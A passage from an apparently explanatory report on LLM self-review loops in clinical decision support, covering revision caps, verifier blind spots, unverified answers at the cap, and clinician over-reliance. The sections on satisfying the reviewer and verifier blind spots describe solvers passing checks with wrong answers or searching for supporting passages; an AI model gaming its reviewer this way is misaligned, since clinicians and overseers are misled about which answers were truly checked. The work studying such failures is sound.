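Rates also differ between types of case. Reitich had Mistral solve arithmetic problems and small systems of equations, then solve them again after reading a solution by Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then checked and corrected the result. Reitich measured the rates of both steps on two samples of 600 problems and combined them to predict accuracy on a third sample. For individual problem types, the prediction was wrong by up to 12 percentage points. Using separate rates for each type reduced the largest error to six points. A clinical developer who measures one pair of rates on a mixture of dosing and diagnosis questions could similarly mispredict accuracy on each type.

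The material in a revision request also affects how often the solver breaks correct work. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 working computer programs, it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material written by Mistral to the same request, Llama broke 100. A loop that adds every new critique to the solver's instructions could become more damaging with each cycle, though this experiment covered only one revision.

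*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, from SmolLM2 1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, over up to five rounds of self-correction. The questions covered ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions, in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Open-ended answers improved in the first one or two rounds, and then accuracy often levelled off or fell as the models changed more right answers to wrong ones. The models changed their multiple-choice answers less often, and a wrong first choice usually stayed wrong. Most medical tests of repeated review use multiple choice, so they may understate both the early gains and the later losses in a written clinical analysis.

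### When accepted answers leave the loop

In the simple model, every answer goes through every cycle, but a real loop stops as soon as the reviewer accepts an answer. Stopping prevents later cycles from making a right answer wrong, but also from correcting a wrong answer that the reviewer accepted.

Take again the invented solver that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer rejects 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Revision damages 30% of the right answers it receives and repairs half of the wrong ones. If these rates never change, the reviews go as follows:

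| Review | Cases reviewed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 810 | 40 | 5% |
| Second | 150 | 84 | 23 | 21% |
| Third | 44 | 21 | 8 | 27% |
| Fourth | 14 | 7 | 3 | 28% |

Repetition can help more than the simple model predicts. Accuracy eventually rises from 90% to about 92.5%, whereas the simple model with matching rates (*h* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.30) would settle at 90.9%.

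An answer that passes at the second review is about four times as likely to be wrong as one that passes at the first. This is because far more of the answers that reach the second review are wrong, not because the reviewer has become worse. A clinician who sees only "accepted by the reviewer" cannot know this, so a system should also show how many cycles an answer took.

In practice, the reviewer also gets worse at accepting right answers. Samanta and colleagues let eight open-weight models review and revise their own answers to non-clinical questions for up to ten cycles. At the first review, the models accepted 89% of right answers and flagged 55% of wrong ones. Across all reviews in the loop, they accepted 75% of right answers and flagged 76% of wrong ones. They accepted a smaller share of right answers in later cycles.

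Selection probably explains part of this. A right answer that reaches the second review usually comes from a case where the reviewer has already objected once. If the reviewer objected because of a mistaken belief, for example that the 0.85 factor does not apply to women over 75, the same reviewer is likely to object again.

Over the whole loop, the models in that experiment corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially right answers wrong. At these rates, a loop improves accuracy only if the solver's initial accuracy is below about 73%. The two gpt-oss models did much better than the others and were also good reviewers. At the first review, gpt-oss 120B flagged 88% of wrong answers and accepted 92% of right ones. Passing its critique on to the revision step roughly doubled its gain, but for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the test, doing so turned a small gain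 into a small loss.

### Ten rounds of self-review on medical questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, ran the most direct medical test of repeating the cycle. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered questions from MedQA, HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) and PubMedQA (the findings of biomedical papers). Each model first wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. It then received instructions to act as a critical reviewer and look for factual errors and flaws in logic. It could either accept its answer, which ended the loop, or write new reasoning and a new answer. Each model could take at most ten such steps.

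| Test | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after | GPT-4o mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

Up to ten rounds of review gave GPT-4o one or two more correct answers over all 2,017 questions. It gained 12 or 13 on MedQA but lost two on HeadQA and nine on PubMedQA. GPT-4o mini gained five or six overall.

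Even the gain on MedQA could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues report accuracies but not how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. A net gain of 13 correct answers would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 40 answers had switched in total.

Accuracy levelled off after a few steps, mainly because the loop had usually ended by then. Few cases in any test came near the tenth step. GPT-4o accepted more than 85% of its first answers on every test. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, but it rejected fewer than 15% of all first answers. It must therefore have accepted nearly half of its wrong answers immediately, and possibly many more. Raising the cap on steps can't correct those answers, because accepting them ended the loop.

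GPT-4o mini revised more often, especially on MedQA, where its accuracy went up and down between steps. The simple model can produce such swings only if *h* and *r* add up to more than 1, which would mean that the solver reverses itself most of the time. More likely, the rates varied between steps or the swings were partly random.

For a single patient, though, a loop can easily alternate between two answers. In the creatinine case, the reviewer might object that the factor of 0.85 is missing. The solver adds it and halves the dose. In the next cycle the reviewer, with no record of its earlier objection, objects that the halved dose may be too weak, and the solver goes back to the full dose. If this continues, the woman's dose depends on whether the cap on cycles is odd or even. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which treats self-correction as a control system like a thermostat, proposes measuring how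 often a loop oscillates and how often a correction makes the output worse. It also notes that existing methods have no way to return to an earlier, better version. Keeping a list of past answers and objections would be enough to detect these reversals.

Both GPT-4o models date from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since. A current model would probably make fewer errors to correct, but it might also be a better reviewer. The available tests of repeating the cycle with newer models are outside medicine.

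*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) had models use a tool to check the web links in their own answers and replace the broken ones. GPT-5.1 finished within two or three rounds on 87% of questions and never needed more than six. Claude usually took three to five, mostly because it had more links to check. In the final answers, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links did not work, compared with 7.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds. The loop needed few rounds when the model acted on the results of a reliable check, but a diagnosis has no equally simple test.

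### An experiment with four caps

In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) varied the cap. Their system answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of web documents. It splits each question into subquestions, and a researcher agent proposes an answer to each with supporting passages. A program checks that the required sources are attached. A verifier then judges whether they support the answer and rule out plausible alternatives. If a proposal fails, the researcher can look for more evidence and try again. The language model is gpt-oss 120B throughout.

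The cap limits how many times the researcher can try again after failed checks on a subquestion. At the cap, the system can keep the finding with a warning attached. The results are for the same 150 questions, 50 of them hard:

| Cap | Accuracy | Hard questions right | Findings with a warning | Average text read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 19 | 128 of 773 | 1.25 million tokens |
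| 2 | 72.0% | 23 | 27 of 636 | 1.15 million tokens |
| 5 | 73.3% | 26 | 2 of 666 | 1.20 million tokens |
| 10 | 66.0% | 20 | 0 of 673 | 1.32 million tokens |

Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads text.

Caps 2 and 5 differ by only two right answers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.3 points in favour of cap 2 to 8.0 points in favour of cap 5, so the experiment can't show which is better. The fall from 110 right answers at cap 5 to 99 at cap 10 is larger, but if that comparison has a similar margin of error, it is only just distinguishable from zero. Three runs at cap 5 gave 110, 107 and 110 right answers, which suggests that results vary little between runs, but the table has only one run at cap 10.

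The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that going from five attempts to ten didn't help, and weaker evidence that it made the results worse. It doesn't show that five attempts is best for other systems, especially clinical ones.

Review itself was useful, since removing the verifier and the checks on sources lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 57.3% at the default cap of 5.

### Satisfying the reviewer

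When the cap was raised to 10, the warnings disappeared, but 51 of the 150 final answers were wrong. If the developers had chosen the cap that produced the fewest warnings, they would have chosen the least accurate setting.

One possible reason is that repeated attempts select for answers that pass the review, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a reviewer accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 20% of the time, and its verdicts on successive attempts are independent. A solver that keeps submitting such answers has a 74% chance of passing within six attempts and a 91% chance within eleven, the numbers of attempts that caps of 5 and 10 allow. Real verdicts are not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but each extra attempt still gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted.

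Turali and colleagues looked at 101 proposals that the verifier accepted after an earlier rejection at cap 5. In 40 of them the researcher had found a new answer. In 37 it kept an earlier answer but cited different sources. In the other 24 neither the answer nor the set of sources was new, so something else, such as the researcher's explanation or newly available context, must have changed the verdict.

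The 37 cases with new sources are hard to interpret. A review should produce better evidence for a true answer. In one case, the verifier rejected a film editor's surname because another listed editor might match it, and the researcher then supplied the full name and credits from both films. But a solver that keeps a wrong diagnosis can also search until it finds a passage that seems to support that diagnosis.

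The fall at cap 10 may have other causes. Each researcher has only 20 turns per assignment, so extra attempts to satisfy the verifier on one finding could use up turns needed for new searches. Also, a count of warnings covers only the findings that the system kept, while the system put together many final answers from whatever evidence it had collected, including 60 of the 150 answers at the default cap. The experiment can't separate these effects from selection or chance.

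Errors that the reviewer cannot detect are a simpler problem. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors into those a verifier can detect and those in its blind spot. In the simplest version of its model, each round removes a fixed share of the detectable errors and none of the others. If 60 of 100 errors are detectable and each round removes half of those that remain, the total falls to 70, then 55, then 47.5. It never falls below 40, even though the reviewer eventually finds almost nothing wrong. The model's least realistic assumption, according to the paper, is that the blind spot never changes. In a clinical loop, revision could also move an error into the blind spot, for example by removing the odd wording that made it detectable.

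A developer can test for this by having clinicians check a sample of accepted answers from each cycle, or by using a second check whose objections the solver never sees, so it can't adapt its answer to them.

### Cost and delay

In the simple model, the benefit of extra cycles also falls quickly. For the solver that starts at 70%, reviewing 1,000 cases in the first cycle adds 54 right answers, or one for every 19 reviews. The fifth cycle needs about 69 reviews for each additional right answer, and the tenth about 360. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) uses this kind of trade-off to decide when to stop, weighing the expected improvement from another revision against the cost of calling the model again.

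The average cost of a real loop is lower than this because answers leave the loop once they are accepted. The invented example with 1,000 cases needs only about 215 revisions in total. If each revision and the review that follows take 45 seconds, this adds about ten seconds to the average case. But with a cap of ten cycles, a case on which the solver and the reviewer never agree would take seven and a half minutes. Cycles have to run one after another, whereas a system that votes among several answers can produce them all at once. In an emergency department, delay may therefore be a stronger reason than money for a low cap.

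In PANINI-DR, raising the cap from 1 to 10 increased the average amount of text read by only 5%, but the median by about 36%. The verifier accounted for less than 3% of the text, and the researcher's searching and reasoning for about 80%. Most of the computation added by a rejection comes from the new work it causes, so a reviewer that uses less computation but raises more false alarms could easily increase the total for the whole loop.

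Some of that money might be better spent on finding evidence. When Turali and colleagues gave the same language model the relevant documents, with no search or review, it answered 93.3% of the questions correctly. Letting each researcher take 80 turns instead of 20 raised the full system's accuracy from 73.3% to 76.0%, but the system processed 2.8 times as much text, and the gain of four answers could be due to chance. In a hospital, fetching a missing laboratory result may similarly improve an analysis more than another round of criticism would.

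### How developers choose a cap

Published medical systems and experiments set very different limits:

| System or experiment | Limit | How it uses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues' exam test | 10 steps | Self-review of the whole answer |
| Wang and colleagues' comparison method for calculations | 5 rounds | Self-criticism and rewriting |
| MedMMV | 3 revisions | Repair of steps that conflict with the evidence |
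| VeReaFine | 3 rounds of retrieval | Search for missing facts before the first draft |
| BAR | A budget that varies by patient | More searching when the first prediction is uncertain |

The limits count different things, so a limit of ten is not necessarily looser than one of three. Zhan and colleagues give no reason for choosing ten, and their curves, which show accuracy after every step, would support stopping after the first few. BAR's variable budget has the clearest rationale. None of these systems appears to have a published comparison of several limits like the one for PANINI-DR.

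*MedReflect* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a medical model to question and correct itself within a single response. This always takes one model call, but it gives another reviewer no chance to reject the answer before the model finishes.

A developer can choose a cap on cycles from evidence by running the loop with a high limit on cases with known answers and recording every answer after every cycle. Accuracy alone is not enough because, as Reitich points out, GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 could result from eight answers damaged and none repaired, or from 17 damaged and nine repaired. The first loop needs a solver that can use a critique, while the second might do well with a reviewer that raises fewer false alarms. With the full record, the developer can see in which cycle damage overtakes repair, separately for dosing, diagnosis and other kinds of case,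 and then confirm the chosen cap on new cases.

A program can also end the loop before it reaches the cap if the solver returns to an earlier answer, the reviewer repeats an objection without new evidence, or a revision changes only the wording. In the creatinine case, it would stop as soon as the solver proposed the full dose again, and a pharmacist could then decide whether the factor applies.

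## Answers that leave the loop unverified

When a loop reaches its cap, the system still has to give the clinician something, which may be an answer its reviewer has just rejected. Developers handle this in very different ways, and few measure how often such answers are wrong.

### How a loop can end

A loop can end in six ways:

| How the loop ends | What the user receives | Is the answer marked as unverified? |
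|---|---|---|
| The reviewer accepts | The accepted answer | No need |
| The loop reaches its cap | In Samanta and colleagues' program, the last rewrite; in PANINI-DR, sometimes the finding with a warning | No in the first, yes in the second |
| The budget runs out | In BAR, a prediction from the patient's record alone if the evidence is too weak | Only by its lack of cited evidence |
| The answer stops changing | The unchanged answer | Usually not |
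| The review is unreadable | In Tanveer's pilot, the original answer, counted as accepted | No |
| The system refers the case to a person | A provisional answer, or none, with a request for a decision | Yes |

An unchanged answer is easily mistaken for one that a reviewer has accepted. *MedCollab* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose agents stop deliberating when the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it have stayed the same for two rounds, or after a maximum of four rounds. An answer that stays the same is only weak evidence that it is correct, since a solver that lacks the factor of 0.85 would return the full dose every time.

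Counting an unreadable review as acceptance is a programming choice, and counting it as rejection would be just as easy. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), a non-medical study, a program checks the format of each verdict and rejects any it cannot read. Six of 512 cases had an unreadable verdict, and the system accepted none of them. A clinical loop could request the review again and, if that fails too, treat the answer as unreviewed.

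### What systems do at the cap

Some systems settle a disagreement by a rule that has little to do with the reviewer's objection. *MDTeamGPT* (2025) takes a majority vote if its simulated specialists still disagree after ten rounds, and picks at random if the vote is tied. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a judge model reads the discussion and chooses the diagnosis. Both give the user a single diagnosis, and unless the system also shows the votes, the user can't tell a tie broken at random from a unanimous decision.

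*iTAG* (2026), a system for generating text that matches a given causal diagram, handles failed runs more carefully. After ten failed refinements, it returns the best draft so far, not necessarily the last, and records the run as a failure. It can choose the best draft because it has a numerical score for comparing them. A clinical loop would need a similar score to do the same, but any loop could record the failure without one.

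An older medical system reported that a clinical note contained no error if its reviewers had not accepted any proposed correction by the last permitted turn. *IryōNLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Corbeil, 2024) describes this system, MedReAct'N'MedReFlex, which was entered in a competition to find and correct errors in clinical notes. One GPT-4 agent searched medical texts and proposed an error with its correction. Five GPT-4 reviewers then scored the proposal from 1 to 5, each on a different criterion, such as validity or completeness. The system accepted the proposal if the average was at least 4 and no score was below 3 (a figure caption gives the minimum average as 3.8). Otherwise, another agent reflected on the reviews and suggested a new approach.

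That default may be reasonable in a competition, where every note needs an answer. But the reviewers might have rejected a proposal that identified the right sentence because its correction was imprecise. The system would then report to the user that the note had no errors, even though it had found one and failed only to correct it. Reporting "no accepted correction" would have been more accurate.

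### VERGE, exit by exit

VERGE is one of the few clinical systems whose developers have published a breakdown of how its loop ends. It looks for early signs of colorectal cancer in the notes of patients under 50, who mostly fall outside routine screening. For each note, it decides whether the patient has each of six symptoms, such as rectal bleeding or weight loss, and whether they have a family history of the disease. Each yes-or-no decision, with its supporting evidence, is called a claim.

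The first agent labels all seven findings and quotes evidence from the note. The verifier checks that each quotation appears in the note and supports that finding. When the label is "no", it searches the note for evidence the first agent missed. If the verifier objects, a refiner rereads the note and proposes a label, for up to five rounds. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

Hooman et al. tested the system on 4,033 pairs of a note and a finding, which one clinician had labelled. The notes came from 326 patients of a public health system in Dallas. Precision, the share of "yes" labels that were right, rose from 0.764 with the first agent alone to 0.849 with the loop. Recall barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.702. The loop removed about 65 false findings and lost about two true ones.

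The claims left the loop as follows:

| Exit | Claims | Share of all | Accepted by the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the first check | 3,666 | 90.9% | Yes |
| Label changed, then resolved | 80 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Label unchanged after refinement | 226 | 5.6% | Unclear |
| Unresolved after five rounds | 59 | 1.5% | No; sent to a person |
| Processing error | 2 | under 0.1% | No; sent to a person |

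The last two rows make up the 1.5% of claims that Hooman et al. report as needing human review. The 226 claims in the middle row are harder to classify because the published description contradicts itself. According to one passage, every claim goes back to the verifier after refinement, even if its label has not changed, but according to the next, a claim with an unchanged label leaves the loop at once.

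The second version fits the results better. Hooman et al. attribute all 59 unresolved claims to labels that kept switching between yes and no. If unchanged labels had gone back to the verifier, it would probably have rejected some of them five times in a row, and those would have reached the cap without switching. So most of the 226 probably left the loop with a label the verifier had questioned and never accepted. That would bring the number of unverified claims to 287, or 7.1% of the total, nearly five times the reported figure.

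Many of these labels may well be right. The refiner received the verifier's objection, reread the whole note and kept its label, as a good solver should after a false alarm. But nobody has published how many of the 226 were right, and VERGE counts them as resolved.

Across the seven findings, 133 final labels differ from the first agent's; 98 of these changes corrected an error and 35 introduced one. Only 80 claims resolved with a changed label, so at least 53 of the changes came from claims that left the loop some other way. The most likely source is the unresolved claims that kept switching, because five switches leave a label reversed, as with the alternating dose in the creatinine case. The published precision and recall count these labels as they stood before human review, so part of VERGE's improvement may depend on the cap being five rather than four or six.

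The published scores also imply about 297 wrong final labels, of which 209 are missed findings and 88 are false ones. Even if all 61 claims sent to a person were wrong, about 236 wrong labels would have gone out without a flag, or about 6% of all unflagged labels. Referral at the cap catches disagreement between the agents, but most of VERGE's remaining errors are missed symptoms on which the agents apparently agreed.

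### What overall accuracy hides

Cases that reach the cap are likely to be the hard ones, since the solver has failed several times to produce an answer that the reviewer will accept. They are also few, so they hardly affect an overall score. Take again the invented loop of 1,000 cases in which accepted answers leave after each review, with the same rates of rejection, damage and repair. If the cap is two cycles and the system then returns the last rewrite unreviewed, the results are:

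| | Cases | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 957 | 63 | 7% |
| Returned at the cap | 43 | 20 | 46% |
| All | 1,000 | 83 | 8% |

A developer can truthfully report 92% accuracy, but if a clinician receives one of the 43 unverified answers, it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Clinical studies rarely give the figures needed for such a table, even when the system records how each case ended. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Iterative Reasoning for the Diagnosis of Diffuse Cystic Lung Diseases*, built a system that chooses among four rare lung diseases from CT scans and clinical information. It accepts a diagnosis only if all four of these conditions hold:

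1. A finding on the patient's CT slices supports the leading diagnosis.
2. Some evidence counts against the leading diagnosis, or for or against the runner-up.
3. The evidence does not contradict the leading diagnosis while only supporting the runner-up.
4. The top two diagnoses have kept their order since the last assessment.

If these conditions are not met within two rounds, the system returns its leading diagnosis anyway but labels it uncertain.

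That is a good design, but the reported accuracy pools accepted and uncertain cases, so it doesn't show whether the uncertain label is useful. On 80 scans from another hospital, the system got 72 right (90%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. If 20 of the 80 diagnoses had been uncertain and included all eight errors, every accepted diagnosis would have been right and a doctor could rely on the label. If those 20 had included only two of the errors, both groups would have been 90% accurate and the label would be useless.

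The closest measure to accuracy by exit comes from cardiology. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions, most of them about real patients described in published case reports. GPT-4.1 mini split each answer into individual claims and checked them against European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times. The study tested four ways of searching the guidelines, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

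Those answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. On manual inspection, 49 (64%) were errors and 27 were correct. A physician who did not know the models' verdicts judged 100 of the claims that the verifier had accepted at its first check. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, an estimated 3.2% of claims accepted at the first check were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). A claim still refuted at the end was therefore about 20 times as likely to be wrong as one accepted at the first check.

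The accepted claims nevertheless contained far more errors in total, because there were 14,274 of them. At an error rate of 3.2%, about 450 would be wrong, or roughly one for every four answers. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only errors the verifier was still refuting. The true share is probably much higher once the errors it had accepted are included.

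Review caused 17 of the 49 genuine errors, which arose when the solver rewrote a claim during correction and got it wrong.

In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, write clinical notes from 250 synthetic doctor-patient conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each note for factual support, completeness and structure. If a note still failed after three rounds, the system discarded it and GPT-4.1 wrote a new one. The system kept 188 of the small model's notes and discarded 62.

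The rules forbid accepting a note with a critical fabrication, so all 13 such fabrications were necessarily in the discarded notes. A fairer test of the checks is how closely the notes matched reference notes that the checks never used. The kept notes scored 0.700 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, and the discarded ones scored 0.646. This gap is unlikely to be chance, so the checks separate better notes from worse ones to some extent. However, shared wording is a poor substitute for a clinician's judgement, and no clinician compared the two groups.

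No published clinical study appears to report the accuracy of complete answers separately for those the reviewer accepted and those returned because the loop reached its cap.

The choice of denominator can also make a system look better than it is. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), which uses logic puzzles, gives error rates only for approved outputs. These rates are useful to someone who will see only approved outputs, but they don't show how often the system fails to produce one. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that finds the hospital database tables a clinical study needs, and they scored every missing or invalid output as zero. Without added guidance, Qwen3-30B found 11% of the required tables by this measure, but it produced a valid output only 36% of the time. Its score on valid outputs alone would have been about 31%.

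*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines two figures that avoid this problem when a developer reports them together:

coverage = accepted answers ÷ all cases

selective accuracy = right accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

The invented loop above has a coverage of 95.7% and a selective accuracy of 93.4%. If the system also shows its unaccepted answers, the developer should report their accuracy as a third figure, along with the number of answers from each exit.

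### When to abstain and whom to ask

It can make sense for a system to abstain, or decline to answer, because information is missing or because the case is difficult, and these reasons call for different responses. The diagnostic prompt in *ROUNDS* (2026) allows a model to abstain when the information does not point to a single diagnosis, but not merely because the case is hard. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether models choose correctly between answering, asking for more information and handing the case over. It also cites research in which models that were good at diagnosis did not necessarily abstain at the right times.

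When a loop reaches its cap on rounds, the reviewer's last objection may help explain why the answer is still unverified. If the objection was that a potassium result is missing, the system should ask for the result. If the solver and the reviewer have the same facts and still disagree, more data may not help, and a person should decide.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) triggers referral with a confidence score instead of a cap. The system's first choice of drug matched the reference in 70% to 75% of all cases, and more often when it answered only high-confidence cases. A comparable signal did poorly in VERGE. Hooman et al. picked out 571 "no" labels the model had been unsure about, and 53 (9.3%) were missed findings. About 6% of all its "no" labels were wrong, so checking the uncertain ones would find errors only about one and a half times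 as often as checking at random.

Disagreement between independent reviewers looks more promising. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck claims that GPT-4.1 mini had accepted. The physician found errors in three of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and in two of the 89 that it did not dispute. Eleven claims are too few for a reliable rate, but a hospital could cheaply test on its own cases whether claims the models disagree on are more often wrong.

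Disagreement between models has to be measured before they talk to one another. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, found that when models consulted one another on medical questions, they were unanimous more often, but their unanimous answers were less accurate. After consultation, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 54 to 57, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues recommend basing referral on the votes cast before any interaction. In a review loop, the equivalent is the reviewer's first verdict rather than, for example, an acceptance in the fourth cycle, which comes after three rounds of persuasion. The first verdict could perhaps be combined with an answer the reviewer worked out before reading the solver's.

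Zhu and colleagues give similar advice for groups of medical agents. If an answer changes from round to round without new clinical information, they would treat it as low-confidence and have a clinician review it. Under that rule, a clinician would review VERGE's switching labels and some answers that a reviewer eventually accepted.

Models also need an explicit way to hand a problem over to a person. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents repair tasks and then blocked their progress, for example by making the files read-only. When the agents needed outside help, they nearly always gathered enough evidence to show it, but 34.0% kept trying until they had used all 80 steps. Adding a tool for asking a person cut that share to 6.7%. The requests reliably named the obstacle, but 36% only partly described what the agent had already done and verified.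 A clinician who receives only the word "unresolved" has to start over, so a referral should include the current answer, the reviewer's last objection and a list of the steps that neither model disputes.

### What a "reviewed" label does to a clinician

No published experiment appears to have tested how the words "reviewed by a second model" affect a clinician's judgement, but research on AI advice in general gives reason for caution. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

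Those suggestions were not labeled as checked. Such a label could plausibly make clinicians trust them even more, but the closest evidence suggests otherwise. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Perhaps readers respond mostly to the advice itself. But "reviewed" is a different kind of label, because it signals to a busy reader that somebody has already checked the advice.

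In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants also corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, found that time pressure increased the influence of the advice and that more experienced participants relied on it less. A hospital is most likely to want a second model's review where its staff are short of time, which is also where staff are least likely to question the result.

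*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on automated aids before turning to software security, notes that people often stop using an aid after too many false alarms. More than a third of the claims still marked as refuted at the end of the cardiology loop were correct, and a doctor who looked up several of those might start to ignore the flag.

Showing the reasoning may help somewhat. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI outputs by how far they would rely on them. They trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones, but made fewer such mistakes with an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 than with a non-agentic one. The experiment measured rankings, not treatment decisions. But *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easy to check. A clinician who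 sees the label "dose checked against the kidney function result, formula not checked" would at least know where to look, unlike one who sees only "reviewed".

### Whether to withhold the answer

The argument for withholding an unverified answer follows from the mammogram experiment. A clinician who has seen a wrong suggestion may do worse than one who has seen none, even with a warning attached. How bad an unverified answer has to be before it is better to hide it depends on the stakes. If *q* is the probability that the answer is right, and the clinician will follow whatever appears on the screen, showing it helps on average only if

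harm of a wrong answer ÷ benefit of a right answer < *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

In the cardiology study, 36% of the claims that were still refuted were right. Showing them would do more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong claim were less than about 0.55 times the benefit of a right one. For drug doses, the harm is usually larger than the benefit. A clinician who checks the answer before acting reduces the harm and raises this limit, so the case for showing it is stronger where checking is quick.

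Withholding answers also has drawbacks, because the clinician loses the ones that were right and may have to redo the whole analysis under time pressure. A stricter reviewer discards more good work. When Fatehi and colleagues applied their acceptance rules to the reference notes in their own data, only 32.4% passed, mostly because the notes were less complete than the rules require. Their system could discard notes because a stronger model wrote replacements, and only one of the 250 conversations ended without an accepted note. A hospital that already uses its best model as the solver can fall back only on its staff.

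A system can also withhold its conclusion and still pass on the work behind it. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. If the creatinine case reached its cap, the pharmacist could receive the patient's age, weight and creatinine, the two competing clearances of 34.6 and 29.4 mL/min, and the question they differ on, but no suggested dose. The pharmacist could then look up whether the formula has a factor for women in less than a minute, without having first read "give the full dose".
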